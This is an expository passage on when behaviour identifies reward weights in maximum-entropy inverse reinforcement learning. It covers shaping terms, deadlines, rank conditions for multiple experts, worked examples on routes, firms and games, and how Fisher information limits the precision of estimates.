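where the semicolon separates the rows. With discounting, the decision at step t carries a factor γᵗ, and these factors sum to 2. The result is

H = [0.393, 0.197; 0.197, 0.098].

The second row is half the first, so the matrix has rank one. Its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −2), the same direction the log-odds formula gave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state their theorem for a finite number of steps without discounting. The argument above also applies to the discounted case with infinitely many steps, once each step is weighted by γᵗ. The difference still matters because a deadline can change the rank of the matrix.

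### Features that are the same for every action

"Is in R" is a state-only feature, meaning its value depends on where the agent is and not on what it chooses. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a documentation page for the EconIRL software library, describes a test for whether the weights can be identified. In each state, the test subtracts the features of a reference action from those of every other action, then stacks the differences into a matrix X. Known differences in reward between actions determine the weights uniquely when no column of X is a linear combination of the others. A state-only feature contributes a column of zeros, so the test fails.

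Behaviour can still contain information about a state-only feature. EconIRL points out that such a feature can influence choices when different actions lead to different future states. For the two-place agent, choosing R leads to being in R, so "is in R" can influence the choice. If it were the only feature, the log-odds would be 0.5·w_in, and the observed 73.1 per cent would fix w_in at 2.

Passing the rank test does not fix the weights either, unless the analyst has already removed the shaping freedom, for example by knowing the reward of the reference action. The single feature "is in R minus half of arrives in R" differs between the actions, so X has full rank. But this feature is a shaping term, so the agent chooses R half the time whatever weight the feature has.

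If actions don't influence future states, a state-only feature has no effect on the expert's behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent whose next state is uniformly random whatever it does. One state has a reward 10 points higher than the others. The agent cannot make visiting that state more likely, so it maximises the entropy bonus by acting at random, exactly as it would if all states had the same reward.

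Cao and colleagues derive the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state, in problems without a deadline. The condition concerns functions v of the state whose expected value at the next step, from any given state, is the same whichever action the agent takes. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when every such function is constant. When each action has only one possible outcome, two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the reward is identifiable if chains of links connect all the states. L and R are linked because the agent can reach either from L.

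So an observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can conclude that w_in is 2. If the observer also allows for a feature "arrives in R", the same behaviour is not enough to tell whether w_in is even positive. Leaving out a feature can therefore make the remaining weights identifiable without making them correct.

### What a deadline adds

The two-place agent's weights are much easier to recover if it makes a fixed number of decisions, knows how many are left and has the same reward throughout. At the last decision, being in R can't affect any later reward, so the log-odds of choosing R are w_arrive alone. At every earlier decision they are w_arrive + 0.5·w_in, as before. This gives the observer two equations for two unknowns. The three agents that behaved identically without a deadline choose R at the last decision with different probabilities: 73.1 per cent for weights (1,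 0), 50 per cent for (0, 2) and 88.1 per cent for (2, −2).

The matrix H changes in the same way. Earlier decisions still contribute multiples of the matrix built from (1, 0.5), but the last decision contributes a multiple of the matrix built from (1, 0). No nonzero u is perpendicular to both vectors, so H has rank two and its kernel contains only zero.

An agent without a deadline generally has the same policy at every step, so watching it for longer gives no new equations. An agent with a deadline has fewer steps left to plan for as time passes, so its policy changes even though its reward doesn't. Take a grid of 25 cells with four actions in each. Without a deadline, 100 equations link the reward to the policy, and they contain 125 unknowns: 100 rewards and one value for each cell. With a deadline of 15 steps, there are 1,500 equations and 475 unknowns, because the rewards stay the same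 and only the values change from step to step. Many of these equations may be redundant, so the count alone does not prove that the reward is identifiable.

Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one expert's behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach any state by the last decision. Its possible sequences of actions must also differ enough in how much discounted time they lead it to spend in each state. If moves are deterministic and the agent can stay put at its starting state, it is enough that the agent makes more decisions than the number of moves needed to reach the farthest state. For L and R, that means two decisions.

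The gain disappears if the reward can change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that the ambiguity then arises at every step, with a new free number for each state. They look for the reward that fits the policy while changing the fewest times. This choice reflects a preference for simple explanations, because the behaviour doesn't establish which reward is correct.

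To identify the weights from a deadline, the observer must also know what the final state is worth to the agent. If ending in R carries an unknown bonus b, the log-odds at the last decision are w_arrive + 0.5b, and there are again more unknowns than equations. The runs can also contain little useful evidence. For the two-place agent, only the last decision of each run separates the two weights, so a hundred runs of fifty decisions provide only a hundred choices that help separate them.

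### Which environments permit identification

Kim and colleagues studied agents that act for a fixed number of steps and whose actions have deterministic outcomes. From a single starting state, the probability of a trajectory under soft-optimal behaviour (with λ = 1) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The logarithms of the probabilities therefore give the total reward of every trajectory, up to a shared constant. Recovering the individual rewards is then like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list only the items and the total, which is possible if the receipts are varied enough.

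Kim and colleagues expressed "varied enough" as a condition on loops. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for some number of steps exactly when the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor greater than one. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying is a loop of length one. Loops of length two and three together are also enough. A computer can check the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

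The condition fails on a chessboard if the agent must move to a neighbouring square at each step. The agent then alternates between black and white, so every loop has even length. Adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one doesn't change its behaviour, because each gain on black is cancelled by the discounted loss on white one step later, and the agent cannot avoid alternating.

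Shehab and colleagues tested identifiability on five-by-five grids, with 15 steps and a single starting cell. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was. They computed the set of behaviour-preserving changes to the reward directly from the dynamics. On the open grid, this set contained only constants for any starting cell, so the reward was identifiable up to a constant. When the agent could no longer stay in place, the reward was no longer identifiable up to a constant, as expected from the chessboard argument.

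It also failed on two grids with obstacles. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, the agent started in the bottom left corner, and a wall forced it to go up the left-hand column before it could reach the rest of the grid. The ambiguous rewards were those in the strip and the column. In the walled grid, the agent has to pass through the column's cells whatever it prefers, so a bonus for being in one of them gives it no reason to act differently.

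Shehab and colleagues then added two landmarks to the walled grid, a burger joint and a charging station. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of two features, the negative distances to each landmark in horizontal and vertical steps. In three of the four placements they tried, no nonzero combination of the features was a behaviour-preserving change, so the reward was exactly recoverable. The features help because they tie the rewards in the column to those elsewhere, and a weighted sum of the two distances can't add a bonus to just one cell in the column.

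In the remaining placement, the features can also produce a constant reward, which is possible with two such distances only if the landmarks are in opposite corners. The distances from any cell then add up to eight, so raising both weights by the same amount lowers the reward equally in every cell and changes no decision. Behaviour therefore fixes the difference between the weights but neither weight by itself. For example, an agent that is strongly and equally drawn to burgers and charging behaves just like one that cares about neither. Shehab and colleagues still count this grid as identifiable, because the reward is unique up to a constant. For someone who wants to interpret the weights, that is sufficient only if the constant lies outside the feature span.

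Based on their theorem, Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze with cheese, scents and traps to give the mouse the option of staying still. This advice depends on the deadline. The agent that moves between L and R can also stay where it is, and its weights are identifiable if it knows which decision is its last. A mouse that doesn't know when the session will end may behave more like the agent without a deadline, whose behaviour did not determine even the sign of w_in, although it could stay still.

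## What do a second expert, environment or discount factor add?

A second expert with the same reward can help identify weights that the first expert's behaviour leaves undetermined, if the two experts have different transition dynamics or discount factors. Shaping terms, which are changes to the reward that cancel out over time, depend on both the dynamics and the discount factor. A term that cancels for one expert therefore usually doesn't cancel for the other, so the second expert's behaviour rules it out.

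A single expert can take the place of two if the environment changes over time, the expert adapts and the reward stays the same, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### More agents between L and R

The agent that moved between L and R had γ = 0.5 and no deadline, and its log-odds of choosing R were w_arrive + 0.5·w_in. Three very different weight vectors gave log-odds of 1. If the observer now finds a more patient agent with the same weights and γ = 0.9, the same derivation gives log-odds of w_arrive + 0.9·w_in, and the three weight vectors no longer give the same value. In the last column of the table, γ stays at 0.5 and the dynamics change instead, so that one move in five takes the agent to the wrong place.

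| w_arrive | w_in | Chooses R, γ = 0.5 | Chooses R, γ = 0.9 | Chooses R, γ = 0.5, one move in five goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 2 | 73.1% | 85.8% | 64.6% |
| 2 | −2 | 73.1% | 55.0% | 80.2% |

Watching the agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 fixes both weights. If their log-odds are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, then

w_in = (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/0.4 and w_arrive = ℓ₁ − 0.5·w_in.

The 0.4 is the difference between the discount factors. If they were 0.5 and 0.51, the observer would divide by 0.01 instead, and an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would change w_in by 1. The weights would still be identifiable, but estimating them accurately would take a very large data set.

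The calculation also assumes that the agents share their weights. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.5 really has weights (2, −2) and the agent with γ = 0.9 has (0, 2). Their log-odds are 1 and 1.8, so the observer would attribute (0, 2) to both. Some pair of weights fits any two log-odds here, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. Larger problems usually have more equations than unknowns, and if the experts have different rewards, no single set of weights will tend to satisfy all the equations.

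The unreliable moves help only if the agent receives w_arrive for choosing R, even when the move goes wrong. The log-odds then become w_arrive + 0.3·w_in, because choosing R instead of L now raises the chance of being in R by only 60 percentage points. If the agent receives w_arrive only on reaching R, the log-odds are 0.6·(w_arrive + 0.5·w_in). This equals 0.6 for all three weight vectors, so the new environment doesn't help distinguish them.

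In that case the feature span contains v(s) − γv(s′) itself, where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. This term cancels along every trajectory, whatever the transition probabilities. Changing the dynamics can therefore separate a preference for an action from a preference for its consequences, but not a preference for reaching a state from a preference for being in it. Changing γ can separate the preferences in both cases.

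### The rank condition for two experts

Without features, each expert's policy leaves one free number per state. If both experts have the same reward, the two formulas for it must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The subscripts mark the two experts. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, which are the values of v₁ and v₂ in each state. The map with 100 junctions and four roads out of each gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns.

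Some equations may repeat others, so the count alone settles nothing. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", which means that the only shaping terms they have in common are constants. Rolland and colleagues noted that this is hard to verify as stated, and turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The vector (I − γT_a)v, where I is the identity matrix, then lists the shaping terms for that action. Placing the experts side by side and stacking the actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns:

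| | n columns for v₁ | n columns for v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | I − γ₁T₁ (first expert) | I − γ₂T₁ (second expert) |
| … | … | … |
| Action k | I − γ₁T_k (first expert) | I − γ₂T_k (second expert) |

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. It can't have rank 2n, because setting v₁ to c/(1−γ₁) and v₂ to c/(1−γ₂) in every state gives both experts the same shaping term, the constant c. If the rank is below 2n − 1, some change to the reward other than adding a constant also leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged.

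Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random sets of transition matrices with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the required number, every time. The rank also reached the required number on a ten-by-ten grid where moves went wrong with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other, although both had γ = 0.9. The reward on the grid depended on the action because it included a penalty for each direction of movement.

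In practice an analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a test based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to changes in different directions. A singular value of zero marks a direction with no effect at all. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With four actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 2.5ε. (The smallest singular value belongs to the constant.)

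All this assumes a soft-optimal expert. Rolland and colleagues argue that the same rank condition holds if any strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy bonus, but *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that identification up to shaping is a consequence of entropy and can fail for other penalties. For example, a penalty on the sum of the squared probabilities is strongly convex but lets an expert never take a poor action, so the expert's behaviour no longer shows how poor that action is.

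### Same environment, different patience

When the experts share an environment and differ only in γ, the condition becomes simpler. Suppose a pair v₁, v₂ gives both experts the same shaping term. Rearranging, for every action,

v₁ − v₂ = T_a(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so g = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the expert takes. If only constant functions have this property, g is a constant, and then so are v₁ and v₂. In Rolland and colleagues' paper, this condition is that the differences between one action's transition matrix and those of the other actions, stacked into one matrix, have rank n − 1.

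This does not depend on the values of the two discount factors, as long as they differ. The same condition determines whether a single expert's behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the state. An observer who cannot assume that actions carry no reward of their own can therefore use a second expert with a different, known discount factor instead. L and R satisfy the condition because the agent chooses its next place directly, so two discount factors would identify any reward on the four moves up to a constant.

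### What no number of experts can reveal

Exogenous variables, such as the weather on the way to work, change regardless of what the expert does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

Suppose a commuter receives one extra point at every step on which the sun shines. The commuter can't affect the weather, so the expected total of these points is the same for every policy. The total is higher in a sunnier city but still doesn't depend on the policy, so the bonus is a shaping term in every city, with v equal to the discounted number of sunny steps the commuter can expect. With m kinds of weather, behaviour leaves at least m numbers undetermined, one bonus for each kind.

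In the previous section's chessboard example, the colour of the square is another exogenous variable, so no set of experts who must move at every step can show whether they like black squares.

An observer who only wants to predict the commuter's route doesn't need to know the bonus, since it wouldn't affect the route in any other city either. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment when the reward isn't identifiable. Someone who wants to know how much the commuter enjoys sunshine needs other evidence. The theorem doesn't rule out identifying preferences that combine weather with actions, such as a stronger dislike of the motorway in rain.

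### Adding features to the test

A short list of features can remove the remaining ambiguity, because a shaping term that both experts share may lie outside the span of the features. Rolland and colleagues extend their matrix to check for this. Let f_a be the matrix that lists the d features of every state under action a.

| | n columns for v₁ | n columns for v₂ | d columns for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
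| First nk rows, one block per action | I − γ₁T_a (first expert) | I − γ₂T_a (second expert) | 0 |
| Last nk rows, one block per action | I − γ₁T_a (first expert) | 0 | f_a |

A vector in the kernel of this matrix consists of v₁, v₂ and a list of weights. The first nk rows require v₁ and v₂ to produce the same shaping term, up to sign. The last nk rows require the weighted sum of the features to equal that term, up to sign. The lists of weights in the kernel are therefore exactly the changes to the feature weights that leave both experts' behaviour the same.

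If the features are linearly independent and their span contains no constant reward, behaviour determines every weight exactly when the matrix has rank 2n + d. If the span contains a constant reward, the rank can be at most 2n + d − 1, and at that rank the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The L and R example has two states and two features, so the matrix needs rank 6, which it has when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9.

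The matrix H from the previous section gives the same answer with less computation. If we add the two experts' matrices, the kernel of the sum contains only the directions that neither expert reveals. For L and R, the unidentified direction is (0.5, −1) when γ = 0.5 and (0.9, −1) when γ = 0.9. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the sum has full rank.

Rolland and colleagues remark that in their setting one expert in one environment is never enough to identify the reward. That setting has no deadline, and the reward may take any value for each state and action. The results in which one expert is enough don't conflict with this remark, because they all restrict the reward to functions of the state, to a feature span, or to values that stay the same as a deadline approaches. With features, the single-expert test uses only the last nk rows and drops the columns for v₂. The weights are identifiable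 if the remaining matrix has rank n + d. A second expert can help when that test fails.

### A firm that invests

Rolland and colleagues applied the test with features to a standard model of corporate investment. In each period a firm has capital k and productivity z. It chooses an investment rate a, and its capital in the next period is

k′ = (1−δ)k + ak,

where δ is the share of capital that wears out. Productivity is exogenous. With 20 levels of capital, 20 levels of productivity and 20 investment rates, the model has 400 states and 20 actions. The observer sees two firms that differ only in how volatile their productivity is.

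Without features, the matrix has rank 552, far below the 799 needed. Productivity alone rules out full rank, and capital adds further ambiguity. Both firms accumulate capital by the same rule, so if they also share γ, any function of capital gives them the same shaping term. Functions of productivity and functions of capital together make up 39 undetectable directions, including the constant, so the rank could not exceed 761 however much the firms differed in volatility.

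The true reward in the model is a weighted sum of three features:

- output, z·(k′)^0.55, with weight 1
- capital left after wear, (1−δ)k, with weight 1
- investment, ak, with weight −1

The first weight means that the firm gains from sales, the second that it could sell its remaining capital at a price of 1, and the third that new capital costs 1 per unit. With these features the rank is 803, or 2·400 + 3. Rolland and colleagues concluded that the weights are exactly identifiable, and their algorithm recovered the true reward.

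### Where the last unit of rank comes from

The equation for capital casts doubt on that conclusion. Take v equal to k. The shaping term is then k − γk′, and both parts of it are combinations of the second and third features, because k is the second feature divided by 1−δ and k′ is the sum of the two features. So

k − γk′ = (1/(1−δ) − γ)·(1−δ)k − γ·ak.

If both firms have the same γ, this is a shaping term for both, and it lies in the feature span. Adding any multiple of it to the reward changes neither firm's behaviour, so the rank is at most 802.

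For a concrete case, let γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Pay the firm one point for each unit of capital it carries into the next period, and charge it 1/0.9 = 1.11 points for each unit it holds when that period begins. After discounting, the payment and the charge cancel. The payment adds 1 to the weights on remaining capital and investment. The charge of 1.11k equals 1.235 times the remaining capital, so it takes 1.235 off that weight. The true weights (1, 1, −1) turn into (1, 0.765, 0). Larger multiples of the shaping term give stranger firms that behave in the same way:

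| Output | Remaining capital | Investment | What the weights seem to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Pays the full price for new capital |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0 | Gets new capital free |
| 1 | 0 | 3.26 | Puts no value on its remaining capital and enjoys investing |

The reported rank of 803 is possible only if k′ in the computed model sometimes differs from (1−δ)k + ak. The most likely cause is rounding or clipping. Twenty investment rates applied to 20 levels of capital will mostly give amounts that fall between the levels, and some that lie beyond the highest or lowest, so a program has to round or clip them to fit the grid. Rolland and colleagues do not give γ or δ, or say how they place k′ on the grid, so this explanation isn't certain.

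If so, the weights on capital and investment are identifiable only because the features use the exact formula while the transitions use rounded amounts. A real firm's capital doesn't move between 20 fixed levels, so its behaviour would not contain this information. A different way of building the grid could also remove it. For example, if a program split the probability between the two nearest levels so that k′ is right on average, the shaping term would be back in the feature span everywhere except at the ends of the grid. The successful recovery doesn't settle the matter, because the algorithm worked from exact policies, which let it solve even a system very close to losing rank.

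In the exact model, one firm's behaviour determines the weight on output, since no shaping term can reproduce that feature, and one combination of the other two weights, w₂ + 0.235·w₃ = 0.765. The second firm gives the same equation, because a change in the volatility of productivity doesn't alter how capital carries over from one period to the next. A firm with a different discount factor would give a new equation. At γ = 0.95 it would be w₂ + 0.170·w₃ = 0.830, which together with the first gives w₂ = 1 and w₃ = −1. The two equations are so similar, though, that an error in either right-hand side would cause an error about fifteen times as large in w₃.

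A rank count does not distinguish a direction that behaviour reveals strongly from one that appears only through rounding error. An analyst can tell them apart by computing the singular values. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the largest is not too many times the smallest, leaving out the one that belongs to the constant. If one singular value is tiny, its direction shows which weights the data can barely separate. Here those would be the weights on capital and investment, and the analyst could then look for a shaping term by hand.

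### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design the environments, whereas so far the observer has taken whatever experts were available. Their expert behaves optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. No experiment can determine the reward's scale or any constant added to it, which Amin and Singh regard as a matter of units. All other ambiguity comes from having run too few experiments.

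They illustrate the second kind of ambiguity with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Its behaviour after the walls are moved shows that it likes y too. In a third maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows how the two rewards compare.

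If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, a two-stage procedure recovers the whole reward. The first stage finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, which shows which one it prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states halves the number left in each round until only the best remains, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent in each remaining state chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

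Each environment tests many states at once, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, seven rounds each for the best state, the worst state and the gambles are enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of independent features whose span contains no constant, this also determines the weights up to scale.

Few observers have that much control. For an observer with a fixed menu of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy rule is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that performs a sequence of tasks for a person. Whenever its behaviour surprises the person, they demonstrate what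 they would have done, so the machine's mistakes determine which demonstrations it receives.

### Other players as environments

In a game, the other players' behaviour is part of each player's environment, so a change in their policies can do the work of a change in the dynamics. The commuter's choice between two routes shows how. One pair of routes gave a single equation for three weights. Suppose a road authority now cuts the motorway toll from $3 to $2, and later restores it and speeds up the back streets by two minutes. The motorway's features minus those of the back streets, and the log-odds of taking the motorway, are:

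| Situation | Minutes | Toll ($) | Turns | Log-odds | Takes the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 3 | −6 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Lower toll | −4 | 2 | −6 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Faster back streets | −2 | 3 | −6 | −1 | 26.9% |

Taking a dollar off the toll raises the log-odds by 2, so the weight on a dollar is −2. Cutting the time advantage by two minutes lowers the log-odds by 2, so the weight on a minute is −1. With these two weights, the original equation gives a weight of −0.5 on a turn. The three situations together determine the three weights, even though the driver never had more than two routes to choose from.

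*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) develops this idea for a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds soft-optimally and whose reward is linear in known features. In some games, a leader who never varies its policy can't learn enough to choose a nearly optimal one, even with unlimited data on the follower's responses. The proposed algorithm uses earlier responses to pick each new policy to be as informative as possible about the weights. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, it roughly matched or beat every method it was compared with, including ones that learned from a fixed policy. The comparison measured the rangers' resulting performance, which can be good even if some weights are wrong.

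In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms that compete over time and show that changes in rivals' policies and changes in the dynamics resolve different ambiguities in a firm's payoffs. A firm deciding whether to enter a market responds to the average of its payoffs over what its rivals might do, so only a change in the rivals' policies can separate the payoff when a rival enters from the payoff when it stays out. But if payoffs are unrestricted, changing the rivals' policies can't remove the shaping terms. That requires a second set of transition dynamics. In the smallest case, with two states, two actions and one rival with two actions, the firm has eight unknown payoffs. Three rival policies under one set of dynamics give rank 6, and a second set of dynamics raises it to 7, leaving only the constant unidentified.

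Features reduce the number of different rival policies the observer needs. With M states and K features describing the rivals' actions, the minimum is (MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up. For five rivals who each either enter or stay out, and at least 32 states, an unrestricted payoff requires 33 policies. If the rivals' effects on the payoff are additive, seven are enough. Features can also make a second set of dynamics unnecessary.

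These policies can be almost identical and still give full rank, but the reward is then hard to estimate precisely. Liu and Lin give the example of a rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. They prove that the smallest singular value must shrink as the policies become more alike, and that adding more environments within the same narrow range doesn't help. If the rivals' effects add up, reducing the variation in policies to a tenth means that about 100 times as much data is needed for the same precision. If the effect of one rival depends on what another does, about 10,000 times as much is needed.

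Their data on American Airlines and Southwest show how large the difference can be. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters they studied, so its behaviour varied little. In their main specification the matrix had rank 42 out of 48, so some of the payoffs that depend on Southwest's presence were formally identifiable. The best-measured of these still had a confidence interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, about six times the range of the observed behaviour.

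## How precisely can weights be estimated from a finite set of demonstrations?

From a finite set of demonstrations, an observer can estimate some combinations of weights far more precisely than others. If a change in the weights lies in the kernel of H, the observer cannot detect it with any amount of data. Outside the kernel, behaviour determines the weights in principle, but estimating them may take a hundred demonstrations or a million. The eigenvalues of H are zero in the kernel and positive outside it, so the observer can use them to tell the two cases apart.

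### H as a measure of information

*Fisher information* is the standard statistical measure of how much data can reveal about a parameter. It is the average square of the rate at which the log-probability of the data changes with the parameter. For a soft-optimal expert, each decision contributes the feature's advantage divided by λ to that rate. Squaring gives a factor of 1/λ², whereas H has a factor of only 1/λ. So, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove,

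H = λ × the Fisher information in one trajectory.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the weights change by a small vector u, the KL divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions is about uᵀHu/(2λ). When u points along an eigenvector of H, uᵀHu equals the eigenvalue times the squared length of u. If the eigenvalue is small, even a large change in w along that direction barely alters what the expert does. The eigenvalues depend on the units of the features, so an analyst should put the features on comparable scales before comparing eigenvalues.

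If the model is right, the dynamics are deterministic, and the number of trajectories n is large, then by classical statistical theory the estimated weights scatter around the true ones with covariance matrix λH⁻¹/n. Small eigenvalues of H therefore produce large errors.

### Minutes and kilometres

For deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting point, H is the covariance matrix of the trajectories' feature totals, divided by λ. For example, a driver with λ = 1 chooses among four routes on which traffic moves at about a kilometre a minute, so the two features, minutes and kilometres, are nearly equal on each route. The last three columns give the choices of drivers with different weights on these features.

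| Route | Minutes | Kilometres | w = (−1, 0) | w = (−0.5, −0.5) | w = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.9 | 19.1 | 48.4% | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| B | 19.1 | 18.9 | 39.7% | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| C | 20.9 | 21.1 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| D | 21.1 | 20.9 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

The first driver cares only about time and the last only about distance, but both take one of the two short routes on 88 per cent of mornings. For the driver in the middle,

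H = [0.43, 0.41; 0.41, 0.43].

Its eigenvalues are 0.84, for raising both weights together, and 0.02, for raising one while lowering the other. After 100 trips, the observer could estimate the sum of the weights (−1) fairly precisely, with a standard error of 0.15. But the weight on minutes would have a standard error of 0.51, so a typical 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −1.5 to 0.5. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take 10,000 trips, or about 40 years of working days.

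Dropping kilometres from the model would hide the problem. The estimated weight on minutes would be about −0.98 with a standard error of 0.15, which looks precise, but the estimate would include the driver's dislike of distance.

Precision also depends on how consistent the driver is. At λ = 0.1, the driver with equal weights takes one of the long routes about once in 500 million mornings, so the sum of the weights is almost impossible to measure. The difference between the weights is easier to measure than it would be with a less consistent driver. A driver this consistent would strongly prefer A or B if the weights differed much, so an even split between A and B is good evidence that the weights are equal. Demonstrations are most informative about a trade-off when the expert values the options almost equally.

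### How fast the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the estimator that chooses weights by matching the expert's average feature totals. For d features, n independent trajectories and deterministic dynamics, they prove that with high probability

(ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w) is at most of order λd/n,

where ŵ is the estimate. This expression is the squared error in the *H-norm*, which counts an error in the weights only to the extent that it changes behaviour. The bound does not grow with the number of states, and the expert need not visit every state. Earlier guarantees for the quality of the fit shrank only as 1/√n. No other estimator can do much better: for large n, a matching lower bound shows that any method will, for some true weights, have an error of at least order λd/n with probability one half or more.

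Random transitions can make the error larger, because the expert's feature totals then depend on luck as well as choice, and the estimator matches both. A driver who happened to meet many traffic jams during the study would seem to care less about travel time than they do. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities of the driver's choices, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to avoid this extra error. But its objective can have several local minima, even in a problem with two states and two steps, so a computer may not find the best one. It is not known whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible precision under random transitions.

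The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for a single weight. In the route example, the expected squared error in the H-norm after 100 trips is 2/100 = 0.02, and each eigenvector contributes half of it. Dividing each half by its eigenvalue gives the ordinary squared error, which is 0.01/0.84 = 0.012 for the well-measured direction and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 for the other. Both errors fall as 1/n, but the second stays 42 times as large. The theorem also requires more trajectories before it applies when the smallest eigenvalue is smaller.

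The H-norm measures imitation well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, once n is large enough, the squared error in this norm, divided by λ, is within a constant factor of the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions under the true and estimated weights. In the example, this divergence averages about 0.01 after 100 trips, so a simulated driver with the estimated weights would be very hard to distinguish from the real one, even though the observer could not tell whether the real driver minds spending time on the road.

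The difference would matter if a motorway opened that took 17 minutes and covered 21 kilometres. The driver who cares only about time would use it on 76 per cent of mornings, and the driver who cares only about distance on 6 per cent. Because their choices would differ so much, adding the motorway would also make the weights easier to estimate. With this fifth route, 100 trips by the driver with equal weights would give a standard error of 0.10 on the weight for minutes. The same precision would take about 27 times as many trips with only the original four routes.

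### Confidence intervals without a feature list

The standard errors above assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Van der Laan and colleagues drop that assumption and construct confidence intervals for quantities computed from the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. They estimate the expert's policy with flexible machine learning and use its logarithm as a stand-in for the reward. Such methods smooth the data to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the random error with more data. An ordinary confidence interval would then be centred in the wrong place.

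Their correction estimates how sensitive the final quantity is to errors in the fitted policy and dynamics, and removes the leading part of the bias. The remaining error behaves like an average of independent contributions, one per trajectory, and their spread gives the standard error. This requires that the expert take every action with probability bounded away from zero and that the error in the fitted policy shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

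In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for the value of a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for the value of a soft-optimal agent in a changed choice problem. Across sample sizes from 2,500 to 10,000, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 90 to 97 per cent of the time.

Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of acute illness among employed Americans in 1987. Each day, the person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers examined what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. They also estimated rewards on the first day of illness, setting the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets.

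| Quantity | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in discounted number of doctor visits | −0.225 (−0.251 to −0.198) | −0.232 (−0.263 to −0.200) |
| Reward for staying at home, no doctor | 0.176 (−0.077 to 0.429) | 0.859 (0.347 to 1.370) |
| Reward for staying at home and seeing a doctor | −1.562 (−1.994 to −1.129) | −0.403 (−1.287 to 0.481) |

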